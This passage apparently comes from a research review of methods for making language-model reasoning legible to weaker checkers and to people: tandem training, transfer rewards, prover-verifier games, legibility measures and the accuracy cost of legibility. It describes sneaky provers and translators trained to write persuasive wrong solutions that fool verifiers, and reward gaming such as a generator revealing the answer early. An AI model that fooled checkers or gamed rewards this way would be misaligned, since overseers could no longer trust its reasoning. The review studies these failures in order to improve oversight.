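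The senior trained with word-by-word turns, so its success with whole paragraphs shows that it learned something more general than how to handle mid-sentence interruptions. When a coin flip at each paragraph break decided who continued, the lead shrank but remained. With eight attempts per problem, it was 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 under strict turns.

### What the junior found easier to predict

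The junior's average surprisal was 0.118 nats with tandem training, compared with 0.129 with ordinary training, which means it gave a typical token a probability of 88.9% instead of 87.9%. The difference was largest on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions. There was no difference on the AIME competition problems, even though tandem training improved performance under handoffs most there. Tandem training can therefore help the models work together without making the wording more predictable to the junior.

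Jiao and colleagues checked whether the tandem senior had simply become more repetitive, which should have made its text more predictable to itself. Its surprisal at its own text was higher, at 0.088 nats compared with 0.064 for the ordinary model. They also compared the junior's surprisal at right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the tandem senior's solutions, surprisal was slightly lower when the solution was right, by 0.008 nats. For the ordinary model's solutions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

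The vocabulary also changed. The ordinarily trained model overused headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while the tandem senior overused phrases that link one step to the next, such as "This gives". To see where this mattered, Jiao and colleagues used another language model to sort steps by whether they made sense on their own. "So L=3 works" doesn't, because a reader needs the earlier text to know what L is. The junior predicted the openings of these dependent steps better in the tandem senior's work, by about 0.07 nats, but there was almost no difference for self-contained steps. A simple rule based on opening words and final colons gave similar results, although it agreed with the language model on only 73.5% of steps.

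These are differences in text, and they could appear if the senior had learned to introduce its steps better while solving problems as before. One example suggests that its problem-solving may have changed too. On an AIME problem, an ordinarily trained model repeatedly guessed an intermediate value before realising that it cancels out and isn't needed. A single example from the ordinary model doesn't establish that tandem training leads to more direct methods in general.

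### Stopping ordinary training earlier

The most important control is for training length. The best tandem checkpoint came at step 120 and the best ordinary one at step 200. A model drifts from its starting point as it trains, and here the junior is that starting point, so a model that trains for less time should be more predictable to the junior. When Jiao and colleagues took the ordinary model at step 120, the junior's surprisal was 0.114, slightly lower than the tandem model's 0.118. The headline improvement in predictability therefore isn't evidence that the handoffs made the text more legible, because stopping ordinary training early did at least as well.

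Stopping early left the ordinary model less capable, with a solo score of 53.14% at step 120. Jiao and colleagues argue that tandem training gives a better combination of ability and predictability. A straight line between the two ordinary checkpoints provides a rough check. At the tandem model's solo score of 54.85%, the line gives a surprisal of about 0.125 nats, and the tandem model's is about 0.007 nats lower. But the solo scores have errors of about two points, so it is uncertain whether the tandem model is really below the line.

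The evidence for handoff robustness is stronger. At step 120, the ordinary model retained 95.2% of its solo score, slightly more than at step 200 but well below the tandem model's 99.8%. Tandem training seems to have taught the senior something about working with this partner that stopping ordinary training earlier does not. Each step of tandem training took longer because both models had to run, and the tandem model reached its best checkpoint in 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary model.

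### A matching penalty with the same companion

To compare two of the joint objectives directly, Jiao and colleagues also trained the senior on its own solutions with a KL penalty for departing from the same frozen junior's predictions. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty changed almost nothing. With a weight of 0.1, the senior's text became as predictable as the ordinary model's at step 120, and the senior retained 98.0% of its solo score under handoffs. But it scored 5.4 points lower alone than the ordinary model, and its team had the lowest handoff score of all.

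A matching penalty pulls the senior toward the junior wherever their next words differ, even where the senior has learned something useful, and the task reward still comes only from solutions the senior wrote alone. Under tandem training, the senior can depart from the junior freely as long as the pair still gets the right answer, so it can plausibly keep gains that a strong penalty removes. However, the two penalty weights differ by a factor of 100, and a value in between, such as 0.01, might have kept more of the ability while improving teamwork.

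### What joint success can't establish

Jiao and colleagues warn that success under handoffs does not prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The two models may divide the labour, correct each other's errors or reason partly independently. This is a particular concern in their experiment because the junior can solve some of the problems alone. It could ignore a paragraph it doesn't follow and start again, and the senior could then correct the solution.

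Their results can't distinguish these possibilities from real understanding. Researchers could count how often the senior repairs a mistake by the junior and how often the junior's next step depends on the senior's last one. They could also test the senior with a different junior, since the reported handoff tests use the partner from training. The chess engines failed with the weakened Stockfish, which shows that compatibility with one junior need not extend to another of similar strength.

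None of these measurements reaches the senior's internal computation, so they can't tell a new strategy from surface agreement.

### A reward for one handoff

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler design, in which the capable model finishes its solution before the companion takes over. A 7-billion-parameter generator writes a full solution. The training program cuts it off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and a frozen 3-billion-parameter receiver writes the rest. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the generator earns 0.1 if its own answer is right and 1 if the receiver's answer is right. A correct solution that the receiver doesn't complete correctly therefore earns much less than a wrong one that leads the receiver to the right answer.

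Unlike a tandem senior, the generator never has to read or repair its partner's text, so it can't earn the reward by correcting the receiver's mistakes. The table compares models trained with this transfer reward to models trained only on their own answers. A majority vote takes the most common answer among 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Transfer reward (%) |
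|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500, average accuracy | 71.0 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500, majority vote | 82.6 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024, average accuracy | 9.8 | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC 2023, majority vote | 60.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500, average accuracy | 24.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500, majority vote | 60.8 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

The transfer reward made the Qwen model more accurate and consistent. The model matched the final MATH-500 accuracy of ordinary training in about 40% of the training steps, though each step took about 7% more computation. The Llama model also became more consistent, but its average accuracy was five points lower than with ordinary training. The largest gains were on AIME and AMC, and they are the least certain because those sets have only 30 and 40 problems.

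The partner's model family mattered here too. With a Llama receiver of 3 billion parameters, the Qwen generator reached 74.0% on MATH-500, less than with ordinary training. With a Qwen receiver half that size, it reached 77.6%. The generator may have adapted more easily to a receiver that behaved similarly, much as the chess engines did with a familiar weaker partner.

After training with the transfer reward, the receiver completed more solutions correctly wherever the cut fell between 10% and 90%. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more robust reasoning. But a generator could also raise this score by stating the answer early for the receiver to copy, and the reward does not penalize this. Deleting the answer from the written reasoning before passing it on, as Yu and colleagues do, would help show whether the receiver was using the steps.

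The sample solutions that Lee and colleagues print suggest that the model's explanations changed more than its methods. The problem is to express an infinite double sum of 1/(j+k)³ in terms of two simpler sums, p and q. Both models group the terms by the value of j + k, count how many terms share each value, and arrive at p − q. The ordinary model's solution still uses the old variable k in one line after replacing it, while the other model's solution is consistent throughout and therefore easier to follow.

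### Teachers that already have the answer

Another approach separates explaining a problem from solving it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give a teacher model both the question and its solution. The teacher has to write an explanation that connects them, and a frozen student model then reads the explanation. The main part of the reward is

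R = S − λD

Here S is the average log-probability that the student gives to the correct solution after reading the explanation. D is the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, averaged over the words of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far. The weight λ was 3. Two smaller terms penalise the least likely word of the solution and the largest divergence, so that averaging over a long text doesn't mask one bad step.

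The teacher could maximise S by repeating the solution. D discourages this, because a student that hasn't seen the solution would give its words a low probability. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 100%, the divergence is 0.69 when the student gives it 50% and 4.61 when the student gives it 1%. The teacher's reward is highest when the student already rates each step as fairly likely and the whole explanation still leads to the solution. This reward would also discourage the premature answers that a transfer reward allows.

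Cetin and colleagues wanted to produce explanations for training other models. The teacher and the student used to reward it both had 7 billion parameters, so the student wasn't a weaker companion. They fine-tuned new students on the teacher's explanations and compared them with students fine-tuned on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as the teacher. Averaged over two mathematics tests and a science test, the 7-billion-parameter students scored 49.5% with the teacher's explanations and 46.6% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter students scored 73.2% with the teacher's explanations and 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On a programming benchmark, the smaller student did slightly worse with the teacher's explanations, scoring 34.6% compared with 36.1%.

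The reward seems to track how useful an explanation is. Before training the teacher, Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations of every problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' scores rose with rank, with a correlation of over 0.89. They also compared the teacher's explanations with DeepSeek-R1's text in the cases where the teacher's reward was higher by the most. DeepSeek-R1's text often mentioned using a calculator or included jokes, while the teacher's explanations kept to the problem and sometimes added a check of the result. These cases show which features the reward favours, but they aren't typical samples.

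The design is limited as a test of strategy because the teacher starts with the solution and doesn't have to find it. Better explanations are therefore no evidence of how the same model would solve an unfamiliar problem. The reward trains the teacher to construct a path to the answer that a student finds natural, regardless of how the answer was originally computed.

That ability can even develop at the expense of problem-solving. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), small added weights adapt an 8-billion-parameter teacher to guide a particular student. Adapted teachers guided the students they had trained with better than the original teacher did. As in chess, the better partners were weaker on their own, solving 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points fewer problems than the original. The loss was larger for teachers adapted to a 1.7-billion-parameter student than for those adapted to a 4-billion-parameter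 one.

A tutoring model rewarded for what its student can do afterwards may be able to raise the student's score by telling it the answer instead of teaching. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) reports that a reward for learning gains is not enough by itself to make a tutoring model teach, and that the outcome depends on how researchers measure learning. It also warns that a tutor trained with only one frozen student may adapt to that student's particular failings.

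*Sherpa* (2026) rewards a teacher for its student's improvement. The teacher reasons privately before each message, and training adjusts both the reasoning and the message. But the student sees only the message, so the reward doesn't require the private reasoning to suit the student's preferences or be something the student could follow.

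## How is legibility measured, and does it carry over to people?

The verifiers, juniors and receivers in these experiments are small language models, but the goal is text that people can check. Only a few researchers have tested whether human readers can check it. All the evidence here concerns written solutions and how readers respond to them, not the capable model's internal computation.

Researchers use five main measures of legibility, and each can improve for reasons other than clearer text.

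| Measure | Procedure | What else can improve the score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accuracy | A small model separates right solutions from wrong ones | The verifier solves the problem itself, or recognises a style that goes with right answers |
| Completion | A weak model finishes a partial solution | The text already contains the answer, or the weak model doesn't need the text |
| Surprisal | A weaker model assigns a probability to each word | The text resembles the weaker model's own writing |
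| Judge rating | A language model scores the text against written criteria | The writing is fluent, though the argument is wrong |
| Human checking | People look for errors, sometimes against the clock | The solutions are shorter or the problems easier |

### Contractors with 45 seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues ran the main human test of prover-verifier training. They took solutions to school mathematics problems from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the model before training, and from two stages of training for correctness alone. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements on a random and balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. They had no calculator, scratch paper or feedback, and each worked for at most four hours to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

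After the model was trained for correctness alone, the contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful. But the solutions to these problems were also longer, and some reached the maximum length. A reader with 45 seconds will struggle with a long solution even if every sentence is clear, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of unclear writing.

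The contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round of prover-verifier training. By the end, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and its solutions were about as easy to judge. The training therefore preserved the model's original legibility but did not increase it.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Contractors were told to judge the whole solution, but Kirchner and colleagues define a correct solution as one with the right final answer, so a careful reader who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step would be marked wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measures how often right answers come with invalid reasoning, using artificial school mathematics in which a program can check the reasoning exactly. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of right answers had invalid reasoning. On problems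 like those in training, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together, so the effect on the contractors' scores may be small.

### The pilot study of sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. This result comes only from an earlier pilot study, which they describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. If they grew tired or careless, their accuracy would have fallen even without the mistakes becoming harder to spot. If they improved with practice, the pilot would understate how much harder the mistakes became. The main study randomised the solutions but included none from the sneaky prover. GPT-4's ratings also suggest that the errors became subtler, but they are not human judgments.

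The pilot also tested provers that had no helpful or sneaky role and whose only reward was the verifier's score. Their verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that training can make a small verifier more robust without helping people, because the result comes from ten people and has the same design flaws.

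### Transfer utility

Human studies are slow and expensive, which is one reason to measure legibility with models alone. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose "transfer utility", which measures how well a weak model can finish a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces (chains of thought) from 12 open models working on competition mathematics (MATH), law-school logic puzzles (LSAT) and graduate science questions (GPQA). They cut correct traces at many points and gave the opening parts to two weak models, with 3.8 billion and 1 billion parameters, which could each write up to 1,024 more tokens before answering.

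First-order transfer utility is the weak models' average accuracy across all the points where the reasoning is cut off. If a weak model is right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time after successive fifths of the reasoning, the score is 60%. If it is always right with the complete trace but never before, the score is 20%.

A trace that opened with the answer could score 100%, so Roytburg and colleagues add a second-order measure. They record the point in each trace at which the weak model first answers correctly, then calculate how evenly these points are spread. The result is 0 if the point is always the same and 1 if every point is equally likely. But each trace contributes only one point, so a model whose traces reveal the answer suddenly, at a place that varies from problem to problem, would also score highly.

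Roytburg and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and ranked 10th of 12 on first-order transfer. Apart from a smaller GPT-OSS model, the next most accurate were Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which ranked 1st and 3rd on transfer. They report a correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and transfer, but the overall figures for the 12 models give only about −0.1.

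Trace length correlates more strongly with transfer, at 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest traces, averaging 5,716 tokens, and ranked 2nd. Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest and ranked last. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, since a ranking adjusted for length still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original.

### Does transfer predict error-finding?

Transfer utility is calculated from correct traces, but a checker has to notice incorrect ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore asked weak models to judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on hard problems. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and adjusted the rest to fit.

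The table shows how strongly a model's first-order transfer correlated with the 3.8-billion-parameter checker's performance on that model's traces. Precision is the share of rejected traces that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the checker rejected. The last column combines precision and recall and adjusts for trace length.

| Problems | Errors | Correlation with precision | Correlation with recall | Combined, adjusted for length |
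|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Planted | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | Planted | 0.82 | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | Planted | 0.77 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.31 | −0.69 | −0.44 |

In mathematics, models with higher transfer also wrote traces that the weak checker judged more accurately. On the logic puzzles with planted errors, higher transfer was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, no useful correlation remained after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that small checkers lack the facts needed to verify graduate science, and a clear trace can't make up for facts the checker can't confirm. Each correlation is based on only about a dozen models, so the middling values are uncertain.

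The study left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. An outside researcher can't calculate transfer utility from a summary, since the weak model would be continuing the summary rather than the original reasoning.

### What a successful completion can mean

A weak model may finish a solution because it can follow the reasoning, because it copies the answer, or because it already knew the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Reasoning that Travels*. Three stronger models wrote reasoning traces, and four weaker models saw them in ten cumulative parts. After each part, the weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

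Alone, the receivers solved 16% to 46% of AIME competition problems, while the stronger models solved 70% to 84%. With complete traces, the receivers came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models on average. They were mostly copying answers, so these scores don't show that the reasoning was highly legible. When receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer.

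When receivers could continue reasoning, 88% of their first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 such cases in which the receiver couldn't solve the problem alone. About half of the partial traces supplied a general approach and about half supplied concrete intermediate results. This is better evidence that the receivers used the reasoning.

The explanation also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared, even when receivers had to answer at once. They probably relied largely on their own knowledge. On logic puzzles with many-part solutions, receivers required to answer at once had seen an average of 83% of the solution's parts when they first succeeded, compared with 38% for receivers allowed to continue reasoning.

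Transfer utility allows some further reasoning, but its average includes traces cut late enough to already contain the answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that traces transferred slightly less well when the answer appeared later, with correlations of −0.12 to −0.27. They take these weak correlations as a sign that early answers don't explain the scores, but copying the answer would also make the correlations negative.

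*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures legibility by showing a reader model the start of a solution to a mathematics word problem and having it predict the final answer. The reader does not see the problem itself, which limits how much its own ability affects the result. In a separate test of "self-legibility", a model reads its own reasoning. Comparing the two results can help show whether text makes sense to other models or mainly to the one that wrote it.

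A right answer can also be a lucky guess. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut traces at many points and had the same model finish each partial trace 128 times. The share of right answers shows how much progress the trace had made by that point. In a fifth of the correct AIME solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this share stayed near zero until very late and then jumped. The researchers read such solutions and found that the model was almost always guessing. Scoring only final answers would count these traces as successful reasoning.

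### Ratings by a judge model

A judge model can rate the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) instructs a judge to assess how well the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning, and to consider grammar, vocabulary and whether the reasoning is in the same language as the prompt. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in another language could therefore receive zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

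The legibility score is designed to exclude the quality of the reasoning, so a clear but wrong argument can get the highest rating. The score is useful to a monitor who wants to follow a model's reasoning, but less useful for predicting whether a reader will catch a mistake, which also depends on how visible the mistake is in the text.

These ratings detect some effects of training. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness alone lowered a model's legibility score by 2.1 points, while training with several "listener" models kept it at 94.1. The judge rated each trace from 0 to 4, so the reported scores are presumably rescaled to 100. If so, all the models were already near the top, and a two-point difference may not matter much to a reader. Jose (2025), whom Roytburg and colleagues cite, used a judge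 for a more severe problem, reasoning traces that contain meaningless text.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about how legible their models' reasoning is, but they define and measure legibility differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report an average legibility rating from 0 to 4 for each of several types of task, using a judge calibrated against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports something similar. Calibration would tie the score to what people find readable, but not to whether they can check the reasoning. The proposal also covers only tasks that the model solves, which leaves out the wrong solutions that a checker most needs to understand.

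### Text that people like and text that they can check

Several studies have compared ways of presenting a model's reasoning to human readers, testing whether text that seems easier to read is also easier to check. None of them trained the model with a companion.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The original solutions were all correct, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. The table shows four of the formats.

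| Format | People who preferred it (%) | False alarms on correct reasoning (%) | Planted errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| A general template, then its application | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

People slightly preferred reasoning that began with a plan, but they found far more of the errors in plain steps. The largest group said the series of smaller problems best helped them locate errors, though that format had the highest rate of false alarms. Each participant judged only one solution per format, so these percentages are based on few judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 judgements and 5 in 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors between plain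 steps and plans is too large to dismiss as chance.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a reasoning format in which every step contains all the information needed to check it. The 37 people who used this format gave it higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use than the 43 people who used ordinary reasoning gave theirs. But they judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary reasoning group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Self-contained steps made the text about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out their benefit.

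Interactive displays may help more. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people checked solutions more accurately with interactive formats than with plain text for most types of error, although the difference was not significant for any single type. In these studies, readers' opinions did not predict their accuracy well. Developers who train a judge to match human readability ratings could therefore end up rewarding text that people like but check no more accurately.

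### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

The best evidence for using a small model comes from Kirchner and colleagues, whose contractors became more accurate over the same rounds in which the verifiers became harder to fool. But this compares averages over a few rounds, and both averages could improve while the verifiers and the contractors still miss different errors.

The most obvious difference between people and small models is how much text they will read. A trace of 5,716 tokens, the average for OpenReasoning-32B, is roughly 4,300 words of English, which would take about 18 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At that speed, a contractor with 45 seconds could read 180 words. A small model processes every token, and the transfer results suggest that it benefits from long traces. Training a capable model to help such a companion might therefore make the capable model's text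 too long for people to check.

People also read selectively. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants checked the overall plan first, others went to key assumptions or results, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. They had trouble with long traces, sudden jumps, and places where the model corrected itself. Several relied on web searches or their own knowledge. A verifier that reads everything and can't look anything up is a poor model of this behaviour.

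Small models also find different steps difficult than people do. Bachmann and colleagues describe an AIME problem about a walker who stops at a coffee shop. A small model's chance of reaching the right answer rose only a little after its trace set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed. It rose much more after the trace put that speed back into an equation to find the time spent in the shop, which most people would find much easier. A capable model trained to help this companion would gain more from spelling out the substitution than from explaining the equations, although a human reader might need more help with the equations.

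Tests with a small model can understate or overstate how legible a trace is to people, because the model and the people may have different knowledge. A small model might lack the facts to follow a trace that a chemist could check, which would make the trace seem less legible than it is. A companion that shares the capable model's training may accept notation or unstated assumptions that would stop a person. Using several small models only partly guards against these errors. Roytburg and colleagues found that different weak models ranked the 12 reasoning models very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91, but small language models may share weaknesses that people don't have.

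A direct test would give people and small models the same solutions with planted errors, then compare which errors each group misses. If a small model catches the errors that people catch, its judgement could replace some human checking. If it mostly catches different errors, it could still be useful alongside human readers, but training a capable model to satisfy it would be a less reliable way to make solutions legible to people.

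## How much accuracy does legibility cost, and can the cost be avoided?

Training a model to be legible can make it less accurate, and this loss is called the legibility tax. If a model reaches accuracy A after training for correctness alone and accuracy L after training for both correctness and legibility, the tax is A − L percentage points. The evidence comes from outputs (answers and written solutions), so it can show how much accuracy a method loses, but not whether the capable model's strategy changed.

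### How to measure the tax

The idea comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by Jan Leike (2022), who later co-wrote the prover-verifier paper. The post describes three drawbacks of making an AI system behave as people intend: worse performance, extra spending on development, and delayed release. The legibility tax is of the first kind.

Leike suggests measuring lost performance as a tax, the extra computation a model needs to recover it. A model that must always make two attempts and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Suppose a legible model solves 60% of problems and a less legible one solves 80%. If the legible model's attempts were independent and a perfect checker chose between them, two attempts would be enough to close the gap, because at least one would be right 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. In practice, a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly and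 checkers make mistakes, so the tax would probably be well over 100%.

Whether that is too much depends on the use. Leike argues that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch. A tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they have no customers to lose.

For a fair comparison, the two models should differ only in whether training rewarded legibility. They should start from the same weights, learn from the same problems and train for the same number of steps. Their solutions should also be similar in length, since a longer solution leaves room to try a second method. The stopping rule also matters, because accuracy can rise and then fall during training.

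In the tandem experiment of Jiao and colleagues, which model scored higher depends on the checkpoints compared. With each model at its best checkpoint, the tandem-trained model scored 0.7 points lower than the ordinarily trained one. With both at step 120, where the tandem model did best, it scored 1.7 points higher. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the experiment is consistent with a small loss of accuracy or none.

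### Eighty per cent against sixty

Kirchner and colleagues applied the term to their own prover-verifier results. Kim and Lee put accuracy on grade-school mathematics at about 80% for the model trained only for correctness and about 60% for the one trained to be checkable, so the tax was about 20 points.

Kirchner and colleagues think this may be too pessimistic, mainly because their prover worked out the answer in the same chain of thought that the verifier read. Any pressure to write a clear proof therefore also restricted its reasoning. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

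Other features of the experiment probably widened the gap. The prover played the sneaky role about half the time, so much of its training went into writing wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy also dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because the two roles shared one set of weights. Each round ended when the sneaky solutions became convincing enough, not necessarily when the helpful prover was most accurate.

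Length probably mattered as well. The correctness-only model had learned to solve each question in several ways, which is similar to making several attempts. Letting the legible prover write the same amount of text, split into repeated attempts with a vote on the answer, would show how much of the 20 points came from extra computation.

The loss of accuracy could also be larger on other tasks. Kirchner and colleagues describe their problems as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions, so there is usually a clear method. Harder problems may have effective methods that are difficult to explain.

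### A solver and a translator

One way to avoid giving a single text both jobs is to solve the problem first and write the proof afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues proposed training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its chain of thought into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026 and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game. The solver and the translator both began as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. Training used 16,000 grade-school problems and went as follows:

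1. Train the solver by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers, then freeze it.
2. Collect 16 of the solver's solutions to each problem.
3. Train the verifier to tell right translations from wrong ones. Each round's translations count twice as much as those from the round before.
4. Train the translator against the verifier in two roles. In the faithful role, it rewrites the solver's solution and must keep the final answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.
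5. Return the verifier and the translator to their original weights and repeat steps 3 and 4, for eight rounds in all.

A translation counts as "faithful" here if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it reaches that answer by different steps. This is a much weaker requirement than accurately describing the solver's computation. The translator is prompted to give the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward checks only the answer.

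Kim and Lee prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. The players are at equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every incorrect solution. The new part of the proof shows that a translator that changed the solver's answer on any problem could get a higher reward by keeping it, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

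The theorem holds regardless of the solver's accuracy. Like the original theorem, it doesn't guarantee readable steps.

In theory, the faithful translator should make even a wrong answer as convincing as it can. In training, however, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of an above-average verifier score when the solver is wrong, so a very convincing translation gets a lower reward than a slightly convincing one. For these wrong solutions, a translation with a below-average score gets a fixed penalty of −2, which is worse still. The reward therefore discourages the translator from making a wrong answer too convincing, but doesn't encourage it to expose the mistake. Because the translator isn't told whether the solver was right, it can respond to this reward only by detecting signs of error.

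### What the translator achieved

On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%, and the original Llama model reached 9.6%. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was improving.

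The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Equal accuracy therefore follows almost directly from the design. Whether the translations are easier to check is a harder question, and Kim and Lee relied on their own reading of samples rather than tests with people.

The printed example is only one case, but it raises doubts about translation, because the translated solution is harder to check than the original. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The trained solver's own solution is in plain English and includes the final step, 42 + 126 = 168. The translation from the last round finds that 126 books went out today and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same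 two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which translation is right, a reader has to notice that the problem calls for a sum that neither one shows.

It also shows that the solver's text was already quite legible. A better test would use a solver whose written steps people can't follow, such as Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model late in training. A translator might be able to decode those steps. If it couldn't, it would need to find its own argument for the solver's answer, which could be as hard as solving the problem.

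The 22.3% figure is weak evidence about the size of the legibility tax in the ordinary game. The same Llama chat model, without further training but shown two worked examples, got 24% on the similar test used by West and colleagues. Kim and Lee changed several parts of the original procedure, including the training algorithm and the verifier's loss. They stopped after the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Since the original procedure resets the prover's weights every round, their prover presumably never got the long correctness-only training that the solver got.

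The baseline prover also had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be a main cause of the tax, alongside the combined objective. Training a prover in the ordinary game, but letting it reason privately before writing its proof, would help separate the two causes. If that prover came close to 57%, the lack of space to reason would explain most of the loss.

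The translator also roughly doubles the computation needed to answer a question if its text is about as long as the solver's, because the two models are the same size. This is a tax of about 100% by Leike's measure. Developers could reduce it by translating only the solutions that someone intends to check.

### What the cheaper methods change

Using a translator avoids the loss of accuracy because no signal from the verifier reaches the solver's weights. The solver's strategy is therefore the same as it would be without a verifier. This may be enough for someone who wants checkable text, but it doesn't help someone who hopes that a legible companion will lead a capable model to solve problems differently.

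Tandem training changes the capable model, or senior, and can still cause little loss of accuracy, although the first results of West and colleagues suggested a larger loss. The senior's accuracy started at 39% and settled at around 30%. But when the senior trained alone with the same algorithm, as a control, its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%. The algorithm discarded every failed solution, and West and colleagues suspect that this gradually shifted training towards easy problems, where most of the successes were. Compared with the control's final accuracy, the loss from tandem training was about 4 points instead of 9.

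The improved algorithm kept the senior's accuracy at about 40%. With a French-speaking junior, it raised the senior's final accuracy from 22–24% to above 30%. Much of the earlier loss was therefore avoidable. Training with a junior may still have reduced accuracy, because a senior trained alone with the improved algorithm might have scored above 40%.

The table compares models trained for correctness alone with models that also had to satisfy a companion. The tests differ, so the losses in accuracy are only roughly comparable. For Qwen3, accuracy is the share of problems the model answered correctly at least once in four attempts.

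| Method | Correctness alone (%) | With legibility (%) | Cost (points) | What the companion's signal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game, GPT-4 family | About 80 | About 60 | About 20 | The capable model |
| Prover-verifier game, Llama 2 | 57.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 | The capable model |
| Solver and translator, Llama 2 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 0.1 | Only the translator |
| Tandem training, Llama 2, first version | 34 | About 30 | About 4 | The capable model |
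| Tandem training, Qwen3 | 55.6 | 54.9 | 0.7 | The capable model |
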